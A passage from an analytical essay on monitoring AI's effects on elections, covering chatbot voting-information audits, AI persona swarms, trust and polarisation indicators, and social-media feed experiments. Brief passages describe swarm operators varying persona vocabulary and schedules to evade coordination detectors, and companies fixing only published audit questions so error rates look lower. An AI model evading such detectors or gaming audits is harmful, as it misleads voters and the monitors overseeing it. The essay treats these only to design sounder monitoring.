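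Both targets won comfortably, so neither case shows what a forgery might do in a close race. The Hungarian case is more relevant to democratic backsliding because the video came from a government that already had great influence over the country's media. Such a government needs less secrecy than a foreign agency and can show the same fake to a large audience through its own channels.

### Was the supply of falsehood ever the limit?

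Sceptics argued early on that making falsehoods easier to produce would change little. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier pointed out that the internet already contained far more false material than anyone could read. Most people see little of it, and those who see a lot usually go looking for it. More convincing fakes would add little, they argued, because a misleading caption on a real photograph already works for people who want to believe it. They also doubted that personalised messages would be much more effective than generic ones.

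Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024. They found no deceptive intent in half of them, such as when campaigns translated speeches or candidates improved their own material. For the deceptive half, they judged that someone could have made similar content cheaply without AI. They concluded that political misinformation depends more on demand than on technology.

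Much of the newer evidence supports them. Personalisation added less than half a point in the largest experiments. The Iranian operators' mass-produced comments attracted little attention, and OpenAI saw strong similarities to older campaigns. Costs have also fallen less than one might expect. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. If most of that money goes on getting voters' attention, producing the text for free saves only part of the total.

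Other observers have reached similar conclusions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI out-persuades experts in studies but finds no evidence that it does so outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI probably does not out-persuade experts outside the lab, but stresses how hard this is to know.

Small effects are hard to detect, so the lack of evidence for them is only limited reassurance. To reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations by comparing two groups in a single survey, a researcher would need about 13,600 people in each group. Ordinary polls are far smaller. An effect of that size could go unnoticed in an election, and could matter in a very close one.

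The sceptics were also writing mainly about posts, images and videos pushed at an audience, and their argument fits some other uses of AI less well. The later experiments showed that conversation is much more persuasive than a written message, so AI has changed the quality of persuasion more than the sceptics expected, even if reach still limits it. Their point about demand does not apply to people who are looking for the truth, such as a voter who asks a chatbot when registration closes. A wrong date could stop her from voting without changing any of her opinions.

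## Which indicators could show that AI is raising political stress?

A monitoring team can easily check whether a chatbot gives the wrong voter registration deadline, but to connect such errors to a political crisis, it would have to measure the steps in between. It could start with how many people ask AI about politics, how accurate and balanced the answers are, and how many people see posts from machine-run accounts. Trust, agreement about facts and hostility between parties might change next. Threats, violence and refusal to accept election results would come last.

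Early measurements, such as audits of chatbot answers, are specific to AI but reveal little about harm. Later ones, such as turnout, are closer to the harm but have many causes, so AI's effect can be too small to detect in them. In September 2026, AP-NORC found that 12 percent of American adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. If each of them asked one question and 14 percent got a wrong or outdated answer, the rate in an October audit, 1.7 percent of adults would be misinformed. If a tenth of those people missed the election as a result, that would be roughly 450,000 people, but turnout would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody could detect so small a drop in the turnout figures, since midterm turnout rose from about 37 percent in 2014 to about 50 percent in 2018, before any of these chatbots existed. An audit could find the wrong answers within days, but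 it couldn't show how many people didn't vote because of them.

The table lists ten indicators, using the United States where countries differ. A baseline here means comparable data from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

| Indicator | Who holds the data | How often it updates | Baseline? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People asking AI about elections | Pollsters; AI companies hold the conversations | Mostly around elections | Close to zero | The wording of the question changes the result |
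| Wrong answers about voting | Nonprofits, journalists | Irregularly | No | The rate depends on which questions the auditors pick |
| Political slant of answers | University researchers | Irregularly | No | People disagree about what a neutral answer is |
| Number and reach of machine-run accounts | Social media and AI companies | When companies choose to publish | Partial | Better detection looks like a growing problem |
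| Trust in news and government | Pollsters | At least yearly | Yes | Scandals and recessions also lower trust |
| Agreement on what counts as a fact | Pollsters | Every year or more | From 2019 | Samples are small |
| Hostility between parties | Academic surveys | Weekly to every four years | From 1978 | Election campaigns raise it |
| Threats against politicians | Police | Yearly | Yes | More reporting raises the count |
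| Political violence | ACLED | Weekly | From 2020 | A few attacks can dominate the deaths |
| Refusal to accept results | Election officials, Bright Line Watch | Each election | Yes | It depends on a few politicians and close races |

### Counting the people who ask

Even the simplest indicator, the share of people who use AI for election information, is hard to measure. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 8 percent of adults were using chatbots for this purpose in mid-October. AP-NORC's figure for learning about a candidate or ballot issue was 21 percent, but it included people who only planned to do so. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) cites a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. A graph of these three results could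 show a fivefold rise or a steep fall, depending on their order.

A question that pollsters repeat in the same words is more useful. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 percent across its markets in a year, although only 1 percent of people called AI their main source. Use was higher among people on the far left and far right, at 15 to 16 percent. If chatbot users later turn out to be more hostile to their political opponents, part of the difference will have existed before they started using chatbots.

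These surveys can also miss people who encounter AI without choosing to. About 60 percent of American adults say they read the AI summaries above search results, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). A voter who reads one while looking for her polling place may not think of it as asking a chatbot.

### A worked example: wrong answers about voting

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

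Suppose that the nonprofit repeats the test and the rate is 20 percent. Whether that is a real rise or chance depends on the number of answers. For a test with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise, the number needed in each round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. With rates of 0.14 and 0.20, the formula gives

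n = 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.1600) / 0.0036 ≈ 610

To detect a rise to 16 percent, auditors would need about 5,000 answers per round.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but chatbots' answers often aren't. Schaul and Duncan's *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 AI-written voter guides found that chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites with wrong information, some of it apparently written with AI's help. Several chatbots can copy the same mistake from the same page. If auditors put each question to m chatbots and the errors have a correlation of r, they need 1 + (m − 1)r times as many answers. With seven chatbots and a correlation of 0.3, they need 2.8 times as many, or about 1,700. Repeating the same questions in the next round would recover some of the lost precision, because questions that are hard in one round tend to be hard in the next.

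An average can also hide which product changed. If all seven chatbots gave the same number of answers, the four without published rates above must have averaged about 7.5 percent. If Claude improved to ChatGPT's level, the overall rate would fall from 14 to about 11 percent, even though nothing had changed for people using the other six. Auditors should therefore publish each chatbot's rate, along with an average weighted by how many voters use each one.

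### The dispute over the developer interface

Anthropic responded to the October result by pointing out that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Companies made similar objections in 2024, when experts rated half of the answers from several models as inaccurate. The testers themselves wrote in the Las Vegas Sun that developer interfaces don't always produce the same answers as the public chatbots. A Google executive said in Bloomberg's *AI chatbots not ready for election prime time, study shows* (2024) that such testing doesn't exactly represent what consumers experience.

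The objection is fair when applied to the level of errors. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) audited six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They used developer interfaces for five of them and accept that a company's election safeguards may be missing there. But a developer interface lets auditors ask thousands of questions under the same conditions each time, which they need to measure a trend.

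Consumer products can change in the middle of a study. Around 2 February 2026, while States United was collecting responses, Google's AI search began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. Before the change, the answers averaged 225 words, and 56 percent mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards, the text was nine words long and never mentioned the website.

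Auditors could settle the dispute by asking the same questions through both interfaces in the same week and publishing the difference. They would need a fairly large sample. If a chatbot is wrong a third of the time and auditors collect 100 answers from each interface, a gap of 13 percentage points could still be due to chance, so "comparable results" from a small check would be weak evidence that the two interfaces are equally accurate.

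### Why audits disagree

Other recent audits have found error rates from zero to more than a third. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, and the newsletter Anchor Change describes one by the think tank Demos on the Scottish election.

| Audit | When | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | October 2026 | Wrong or outdated answers on voting logistics | 14% |
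| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | June 2026 | Wrong or outdated answers | 12% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | June 2026 | Wrong or outdated answers | 18% |
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | Answers with a verifiable error | 7–8% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | Answers with a verifiable error | 0% |
| Forum AI | Published May 2026 | Election answers with a factual error | 36% |
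| Demos | 2026 Scottish election | Questions that drew misinformation | 34% |

Much of the variation probably comes from the questions. De la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose ten states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, where outdated answers are most likely. States United tested six states in its first round but three in its second, so its improved second-round results are not directly comparable with the first. At least 79 of the 402 second-round answers were just lists of links, which contain almost nothing that could be wrong.

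The definition of an error matters as much. The error rate De la Fuente and colleagues found in English rises from 12 to 29 percent if it includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter needed. In States United's second round, which found no errors, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list of candidates in 89 percent of its answers about governors' races. For someone trying to vote, a missing deadline can be as bad as a wrong one. None of these rates can serve as a baseline for another audit, so a monitoring team would have to choose one set of questions and keep using it.

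A chatbot can favour one party using only true statements, so accuracy audits don't measure slant. Researchers at MIT looked for changes in chatbots' answers, so they didn't have to define a neutral answer. Fortune (2025) reports that they put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. With daily data, researchers can date a sudden shift and compare it with the news and the company's updates to the model. An annual audit would show only that something had changed during the year.

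### Swarms of AI personas

The Iranian comments that OpenAI found in 2026 attracted little attention. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of a more capable threat, the malicious swarm, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. They define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little supervision and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of them.

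Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, and a thousand apparently independent accounts may all belong to one operator. A swarm of such accounts could also harass a journalist until she withdraws from public life, or fill the web with text for AI companies to collect as training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already seems to be trying to influence training data this way, by duplicating articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit.

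Most of these harms are still projections, and Schroeder and colleagues describe them as conditional. They also cite evidence that large campaigns can achieve little. When Russia's Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 US election, 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI can overcome the costs and delays of a campaign run by people. But producing posts faster would not by itself get them seen beyond that 1 percent. Monitors therefore need to know how many different people saw a campaign, which matters more than how many accounts it used.

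The article proposes that platforms find swarms by continuously scanning live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination, under public audit. The detectors would analyze how accounts behave, not whether their posts are true, so no central authority would have to judge truth. Researchers would test the detectors on simulated swarms, and platforms would publish audited figures for bot traffic. An "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies, would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified incident reports.

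Swarm detectors, like forecasts of rare crises, can raise many false alarms because their targets are rare. Suppose that 10,000 of a platform's million accounts belong to swarms, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of genuine accounts. It would flag 9,000 swarm accounts and 19,800 genuine ones, so only 31 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to swarms. Many of the people wrongly flagged could be protesters, because real movements also post in bursts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that problem and the danger that governments would apply detection rules selectively. The detectors' results are safer as a measure of the overall trend than as grounds for removing particular accounts.

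### Trust, hostility and violence

Trust in news fell to 37 percent in 2026, its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015, and it fell in 29 of 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Chatbot use for news rose in the same year. AI may have damaged trust, people who had already lost trust in the news may have turned to chatbots, or the two trends may be unrelated.

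Surveys of what people accept as fact have an older baseline. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent of Americans were extremely or very likely to consider information factual if scientists had verified it, compared with 55 percent in 2019, 63 percent in 2020 and 53 percent in 2024. With about 1,000 people in each poll, the four-point fall since 2024 could be chance. The eight-point rise from 2019 to 2020 came before public chatbots, so a warning triggered by any four-point change would have gone off without them. Only 20 percent of people in the 2026 poll thought it was easy to verify AI-generated information, but that question has no baseline from before AI.

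Hostility between parties has the longest record. In the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, people have rated the parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) since 1978, but the main survey now runs only every four years. The Polarization Research Lab, a group of American universities, began weekly surveys of partisan hostility in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Those two months led up to a midterm election and are a poor guide to normal levels, so the older survey is still necessary.

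Threats are closer to violence but even less specific to AI. The US Capitol Police investigated 3,939 threats and other concerning statements in 2017 and 9,625 in 2021, so the total more than doubled before ChatGPT existed. It fell to 7,501 in 2022, then rose in each of the next two years, reaching 9,474 in 2024. This timing doesn't show a simple link to AI. The total would be more informative if the police recorded whether a threat repeated a false claim and where the person who made the threat had read it.

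Refusal to accept election results is the indicator closest to democratic breakdown, and one of the hardest to interpret. A losing candidate may refuse because supporters already believe there was fraud, or the refusal may create that belief. Few candidates lose narrowly enough for their acceptance to be in question, so if refusals rise from one to three, a monitoring team can infer very little about the wider information environment.

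### What existing monitors miss

Nobody tracks AI propaganda all the way from prompt to audience. AI companies' threat reports, such as OpenAI's, are the best source on what propagandists do with chatbots. But each report covers only one company's products, has limited information about who read the results, and includes only what the company decides to publish. Social media companies can count the readers but usually can't tell which model wrote a post. AI companies and social media companies would have to match their records to follow a whole campaign.

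Incident databases collect cases from many companies. Editors of the AI Incident Database add reported harms, mostly from news stories, and the OECD's incident monitor searches the news automatically. Both are useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong. Their totals are poor indicators, because they will include a forged video of a president but probably miss a wrong polling address in a small county. The totals can also rise because editors have become more interested in AI.

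The European Digital Media Observatory, which the European Commission funds, connects fact-checkers through national and regional hubs. Its monthly briefs report the share of fact-checks that involve AI-generated material. This series is regular and covers many languages, but it measures what fact-checkers choose to investigate. If they publish 1,000 articles a month and the number about AI-generated material rises from 80 to 160, the share doubles even if the public saw no more of it.

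Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act helps overcome some of these limits by letting approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can use the data to study risks that include harm to elections. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the project's independence and data security before sending the request to the company. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. Researchers could use them to learn how many people saw posts from a network of fake accounts, which they can rarely learn from public data. The law also covers access to public posts, and the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 partly for obstructing that access.

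Article 40 covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a service that the Commission has designated as very large. Even then, researchers could not expect to read private conversations about whom to vote for, which are far more sensitive than public posts. This is the largest gap in the system. Audits show how chatbots answer test questions, but auditors don't know what voters really ask, how they phrase it or what they ask next. Volunteers can give researchers their chat histories, but people with something embarrassing in theirs are less likely to volunteer.

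Companies could fill part of the gap without releasing any conversations. They can count topics, as Anthropic did when it estimated that elections and voting made up about 0.51 percent of American conversations. They could publish such counts every week for each country, along with the share of answers that linked to an official election site. They could also let an outside auditor check the software that sorts the conversations. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, governments or the companies would give universities and civil society groups funding and data for independent audits.

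Existing monitors are losing funding and tools. NDI's *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters* (2026), a guide to monitoring generative AI for citizen election observers, notes that funding for such observers is falling worldwide. Machine Learning for Peace stopped updating its data after its funding ended. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts. A data series that stops in the middle of an election cycle loses much of its value, because nobody can collect the missing months of data later.

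### When people adapt to the indicator

An indicator usually becomes less reliable once people know that someone is watching it. Older detectors look for accounts that post the same things at the same times. Operators who know this can give each persona its own vocabulary and schedule, and Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to learn to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. What the monitors record is

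accounts found = actual accounts × share detected

If the actual number doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 in a year while the share detected falls from 60 to 25 percent, the published count drops from 6,000 to 5,000, which would look like an improvement. Platforms can estimate the share detected by regularly testing their detectors on simulated swarms, although the simulations will lag behind the newest tactics.

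Companies adapt too, often for good reasons. If an audit finds that a chatbot gives the wrong deadline for Ohio, the company should correct it. But if engineers fix only the answers to the published questions, the measured error rate will fall while most voters remain no better informed. Anchor Change suggests that the Scottish election probably wasn't a high enough priority for AI companies, and that they would probably work on the American midterms first. If so, an audit of the elections that companies care about most would understate the errors elsewhere.

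Auditors can protect against this by keeping half of their questions secret and replacing some of them each round. If errors fall from 14 to 6 percent on the public questions but only to 13 percent on the secret ones, the company has mostly just fixed its answers to the questions it could see. The secret questions should cover small counties and less common languages, where public attention is least likely to have prompted a fix.

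Some operators may want to be caught. Schroeder and colleagues point out that news of a swarm can spread as much doubt as the swarm itself, and that people can discredit a real opponent by calling him a bot. Publishing a monthly count, along with its uncertainty, helps such operators less than dramatically announcing each network.

### Setting alarm levels in advance

A team that decides what counts as alarming after seeing the data will find something alarming in most months. If the ten indicators vary independently and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in any round is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To lower that to about 5 percent, the team would have to limit the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent for each indicator. The chatbot audit would then need about 1,040 answers per round instead of 610. Many teams could not collect that much extra data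 for every indicator, and might do better to choose three or four in advance and treat the rest as background.

Before the next round, the audit team could publish a rule for when to raise the alarm. With 610 independent answers each time and a starting rate of 14 percent, a result of about 18 percent or more would be unlikely to arise by chance. The team could then repeat the test within two weeks with fresh questions, and raise the alarm only if the second result was also above 18 percent. For some errors, one confirmed answer is enough reason to contact the company without waiting for a statistical test. For example, De la Fuente and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the midterms as 4 November, a day late.

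Threats and party hostility usually rise during a campaign, so the team should compare indicators that follow the election calendar with the same point in earlier election cycles. For example, it should compare October 2026 with October 2022 or 2018, not with the previous spring. The team should also decide which groups to compare, since a fall in trust across the whole population could have many causes besides AI.

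The rule should also include a condition for ending the alarm, such as two rounds below 16 percent. The Center for Systemic Peace rated the United States as high-risk for nine years before the event that it counts as confirming the rating. Without an end condition, an alarm about AI could stay on just as long, and people would stop paying attention well before then.

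## How could AI's effect be separated from other causes?

Chatbots spread while democracies were under pressure from many other causes. In the four years after ChatGPT's release, prices rose sharply in many countries, social media companies changed how they rank and moderate posts, and an American president greatly expanded his own power. Anything that grew steadily over those years will correlate closely with chatbot use, whether or not the two are connected. To isolate AI's effect, researchers need a comparison in which exposure to AI differs and the other causes stay the same.

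### Too few breakdowns to count

Comparing how often countries decline now with how often they did before chatbots could easily miss AI's effect. About 4 percent of countries go through an adverse regime transition in a typical two-year period, so the expected number among 170 countries is about seven (170 × 0.04 = 6.8). If AI raised the rate by a quarter, which would be a lot for a single cause, the expected number would rise to 8.5. That increase is smaller than the change of two or three, in either direction, that chance alone often produces.

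To detect such a rise reliably, researchers need a period long enough for the old rate to produce

E = (1.96 + 0.84 × √r)² / (r − 1)²

transitions, where r is the new rate divided by the old one. The 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as in the audit of chatbot answers. With r = 1.25, the formula gives

E = (1.96 + 0.94)² / 0.0625 ≈ 134

At 6.8 transitions every two years, that takes about 40 years. A shorter record can reveal only a larger effect.

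| Years of data | Transitions expected at the old rate | Smallest rise that researchers could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 84% |
| 10 | 34 | 51% |
| 20 | 68 | 36% |
| 40 | 136 | 25% |

These figures are too optimistic because they assume that researchers know the old rate exactly, that it would have stayed constant without AI, and that one country's transition has no effect on another's. If researchers had to estimate the old rate from an earlier period of the same length, they would need about 282 expected transitions in each period, or 83 years of data from before chatbots and 83 years from after.

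The rate also varies, from about two transitions a year to seventeen in the V-Dem Institute's range. If the expected number were always seven, a count of seventeen or more would occur less than once in a thousand periods. Recessions, wars and the example of a neighbour's coup can make several countries less democratic at the same time. If this clustering doubled the variance of the count, the 40 years would become 80.

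Comparing countries with heavy and light AI use leaves even fewer events in each group, and the heavy users tend to be rich countries, where democracy was safer to begin with. Any comparison of this kind is also difficult because, as Van Lit points out, a democracy that hasn't declined may be resilient or may never have faced a serious threat.

### Trials of chatbots

Researchers can learn much more about earlier links in the causal chain, such as what people know, whether they trust elections and how they feel about the other party. They can survey thousands of people on these topics every week and decide by lottery who gets a chatbot. The lottery makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, including how prices and the president affect them.

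No published trial seems to have taken chatbots away from randomly chosen people and then measured their politics. Such a trial would be practical. The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* describes a study that blocks participants' AI for part of a two-week period, first with a way to bypass the block and then without one, but it measures thinking, productivity and stress, not politics.

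The recent political trials vary what a chatbot says, rather than whether people have one. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), which began with a survey of Democrats and Republicans in September 2025, found that conversations that went against partisans' expectations, such as disagreement from their own side or agreement from the other, reduced polarisation. This is useful to someone designing a chatbot, but it doesn't show whether having a chatbot makes partisans more hostile.

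The eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues came closer to everyday use, but again every group had a chatbot. It also shows how easily a trial can go wrong. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the group with the altered chatbot to see its remarks on basic income, but only a third had done so after five weeks. They then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60 percent. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks. They made these changes for every group, so the comparison stayed fair.

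### The Facebook and Instagram experiments

The experiments that academics and Meta ran around the 2020 American election are the best guide to what larger trials could achieve. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and Meta could not block publication of the results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). In a second trial, Guess and his collaborators removed reshared posts (also described in Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues moved posts from politically similar friends, pages and groups down the feed to weaken echo chambers (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people $150 to deactivate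 their accounts for six weeks and compared them with people paid $25 to do so for one week (*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, 2024). In another trial, many of the same researchers removed political adverts (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

| Change | Participants | Length | Effect on use or content |
|---|---|---|---|
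| Newest posts first | 23,000 on Facebook, 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Less time on both platforms, more untrustworthy posts |
| No reshared posts | 23,000 on Facebook | 3 months | Less political news |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | 3 months | Such posts made up 36% of the feed, not 54% |
| No account | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | 6 weeks | Daily use fell by about 83% |
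| No political adverts | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 6 weeks | A loss of 23 adverts a week on Facebook, 6 on Instagram |

None of these changes had a significant effect on polarisation. Leaving Facebook reduced political activity, mostly online, by 0.17 standard deviations. People who left also knew less about recent news, though they may have believed less misinformation. Removing reshared posts also reduced knowledge of the news.

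The trials on polarisation are strong evidence against a large effect within a few weeks, but much weaker evidence against a slow contribution over a decade. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that hostility between American parties has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. In their trial, leaving Facebook reduced it by 0.031 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from zero to 0.062. The result was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the estimate equals about a year and a half of growth at that rate. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more, which is nearly six years of growth.

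Participants in the Facebook deactivation trial were also more liberal and more interested in civic content than most users, though the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. Meta invited 10.6 million people, and 19,857 ended up in the main sample. In the advertising trial, removing adverts was unlikely to change many minds, because most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters and the most common purpose was to raise money.

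Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the project, could not say why attitudes hadn't changed. In UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023), they suggested that the trials may have been too short, that people had already been using the platforms for many years, or that people had other sources of information. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, considered the studies rigorous but thought Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence.

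### A comparison that changed partway through

The most serious criticism, made later, was that the control condition had changed during the three-month trials. In the trial of the chronological feed, the control group used Facebook's ranked feed, to which Meta made 63 emergency changes during the trials, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 percent from election day.

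Guess and colleagues reported 41 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent drop, the ranked feed would have had about 22 percent less without them (1 − 0.59/0.76). This correction is rough, because the drop began 40 days into a 91-day trial and the two teams measured untrustworthy content differently. But the ordinary feed probably protected people from misinformation less than the trial suggested.

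The consequences for attitudes are harder to work out. If Facebook's ordinary feed polarises people more than its emergency feed did, the trial understated the benefit of switching off the ordinary feed. This problem largely doesn't affect the deactivation and advertising trials, because they ended around election day.

Bagchi and colleagues point out that researchers register their plans but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and that a company that knows it is being studied could make its product look better. AI companies update their models often, so an update could have the same effect in a chatbot trial even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. Researchers could avoid this problem by using one version of the model for the whole trial, or by getting a dated log of every change.

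### Switching on and switching off

Taking a technology away may not undo what it has already done. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment, run without X's involvement, that randomly assigned American users to the platform's ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It also made them 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative opinion of Ukraine's president. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed hostility between parties.

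The likely reason, Gauthier and colleagues found, is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. But the two groups also differed from the start. The 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, may have been easier to influence than the other 3,759.

If the first explanation is right, a trial that takes chatbots away from people who have used them for three years could show no effect even if the chatbots had changed their views in the first month. A better trial would recruit people who don't use chatbots and give access to a random half of them. Recruitment gets harder every year, as the remaining non-users become fewer and less typical.

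### Bans, releases and updates

Sometimes a government or company changes access to AI for its own reasons, and researchers can use the change as a natural experiment. They usually calculate

effect = change where access changed − change in similar places where it didn't

If trust in government fell by 5 points in a country that lost access to AI and by 4 points in its neighbours, the estimated effect of losing access would be a fall of 1 point. This assumes that trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in each country. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether trust rose and fell together in these countries in earlier years.

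Italy provided such an experiment on 31 March 2023, when its data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT that lasted about four weeks. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizable fall in output that soon ended, apparently because Italians got around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that other tools, including the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, stayed available. The ban therefore briefly reduced access to AI but did not remove it.

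These studies measured programmers' work, and an effect on political attitudes would have been hard to detect. Suppose that 10 percent of Italians used ChatGPT, that half of them got round the block, and that losing access changed a user's trust in government by 0.05 standard deviations. The national average would change by 0.0025 standard deviations, and a researcher would need to survey about 2.5 million people in each country to detect that. A survey limited to people who had used ChatGPT before the ban would need about 25,000 in each country, which would still be difficult to arrange in four weeks.

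Staggered releases allow longer comparisons between places with and without an AI feature. Google's AI search summaries, for example, reached American users in May 2024 and several European countries in March 2025. But comparing the United States with Europe over those months would also pick up the effects of the US presidential election. Neighbouring countries that got the feature at different times would make a better comparison.

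A launch date is much weaker evidence when everyone gets the product at once. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that comments on one platform became more ideologically polarised after ChatGPT's release. But the US midterm elections had taken place three weeks earlier, and a congressional committee referred Donald Trump for prosecution three weeks later. The researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates, which is a good check against a gradual trend but can't rule out the effect of an event close to the real date. They also caution that people's posts changed, but not necessarily their beliefs.

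An update to one chatbot can help separate its effect from that of other events, because people who use rival chatbots see the same news without getting the update. When Google's AI search began replacing written answers to election questions with links in February 2026, a researcher with a weekly survey could have checked whether its users became less sure of how to register to vote, compared with people who relied on ChatGPT. Companies rarely announce such changes, so the researcher would also need regular audits to find the date. Outages last only hours, too short for attitudes to change, but a researcher could see whether more people visit official election websites while a chatbot is down.

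### What trials on individuals miss

In the Facebook trials, people who gave up their accounts still had friends, politicians and newspapers that used Facebook. Iyer mentions a similar problem with the chronological feed, which still showed posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked. When researchers compare the treatment group with the control group, they miss any effect that reaches both equally. Allcott and colleagues warned that closing the platforms altogether could have broader effects on what the media cover and how people get information.

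Suppose using a chatbot lowers a person's trust in elections by 0.03 standard deviations, and living in a country where everyone uses chatbots lowers it by another 0.10, because people see news about fakes and hear politicians dismiss real evidence. A perfect trial of individual chatbot use would find a drop of 0.03, but average trust in the country would have fallen by 0.13.

Trials of ordinary users also provide almost no evidence about elites. A random sample of 20,000 American adults has about a 4 percent chance of including a member of Congress. Yet Goldstone and colleagues thought the danger in factional democracies came from relations among political elites. A few hundred politicians who mistake machine-written messages for public opinion could matter more than a slight change in millions of voters. Journalists are another small group with a large influence. If one of them repeats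 an AI error, it can reach both the treatment group and the control group.

Researchers can capture some of these effects by randomising whole communities, newsrooms or legislators' offices. This makes estimates much less precise, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. With 100 people in each of 200 towns and a correlation of 0.02 between answers from people in the same town, 20,000 interviews provide about as much information as 6,700 independent ones. The smallest effect that researchers could reliably detect would be about 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.04 if they randomised individuals. Comparing towns would still miss effects that spread through national news coverage, because it reaches all of them.

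### Combining weak evidence

Even a good trial tests only one link in a causal chain, and the uncertainty grows when researchers combine several links. Suppose trials showed that AI raised polarisation by 0.01 on van Lit's scale from 0 to 1. By his most cautious central estimate, the odds that backsliding begins would rise by about 18 percent, but his confidence interval runs from 2 to 38 percent. This calculation also assumes that his result is causal and not due to chance.

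Since no single study will settle the question, a monitoring team needs a rule for adding up partial evidence. Before collecting any data, it should write down the rival explanations and how likely each possible finding would be under each of them. The weight of a finding is its probability if AI is a cause, divided by its probability under whichever rival fits it best. The team then calculates

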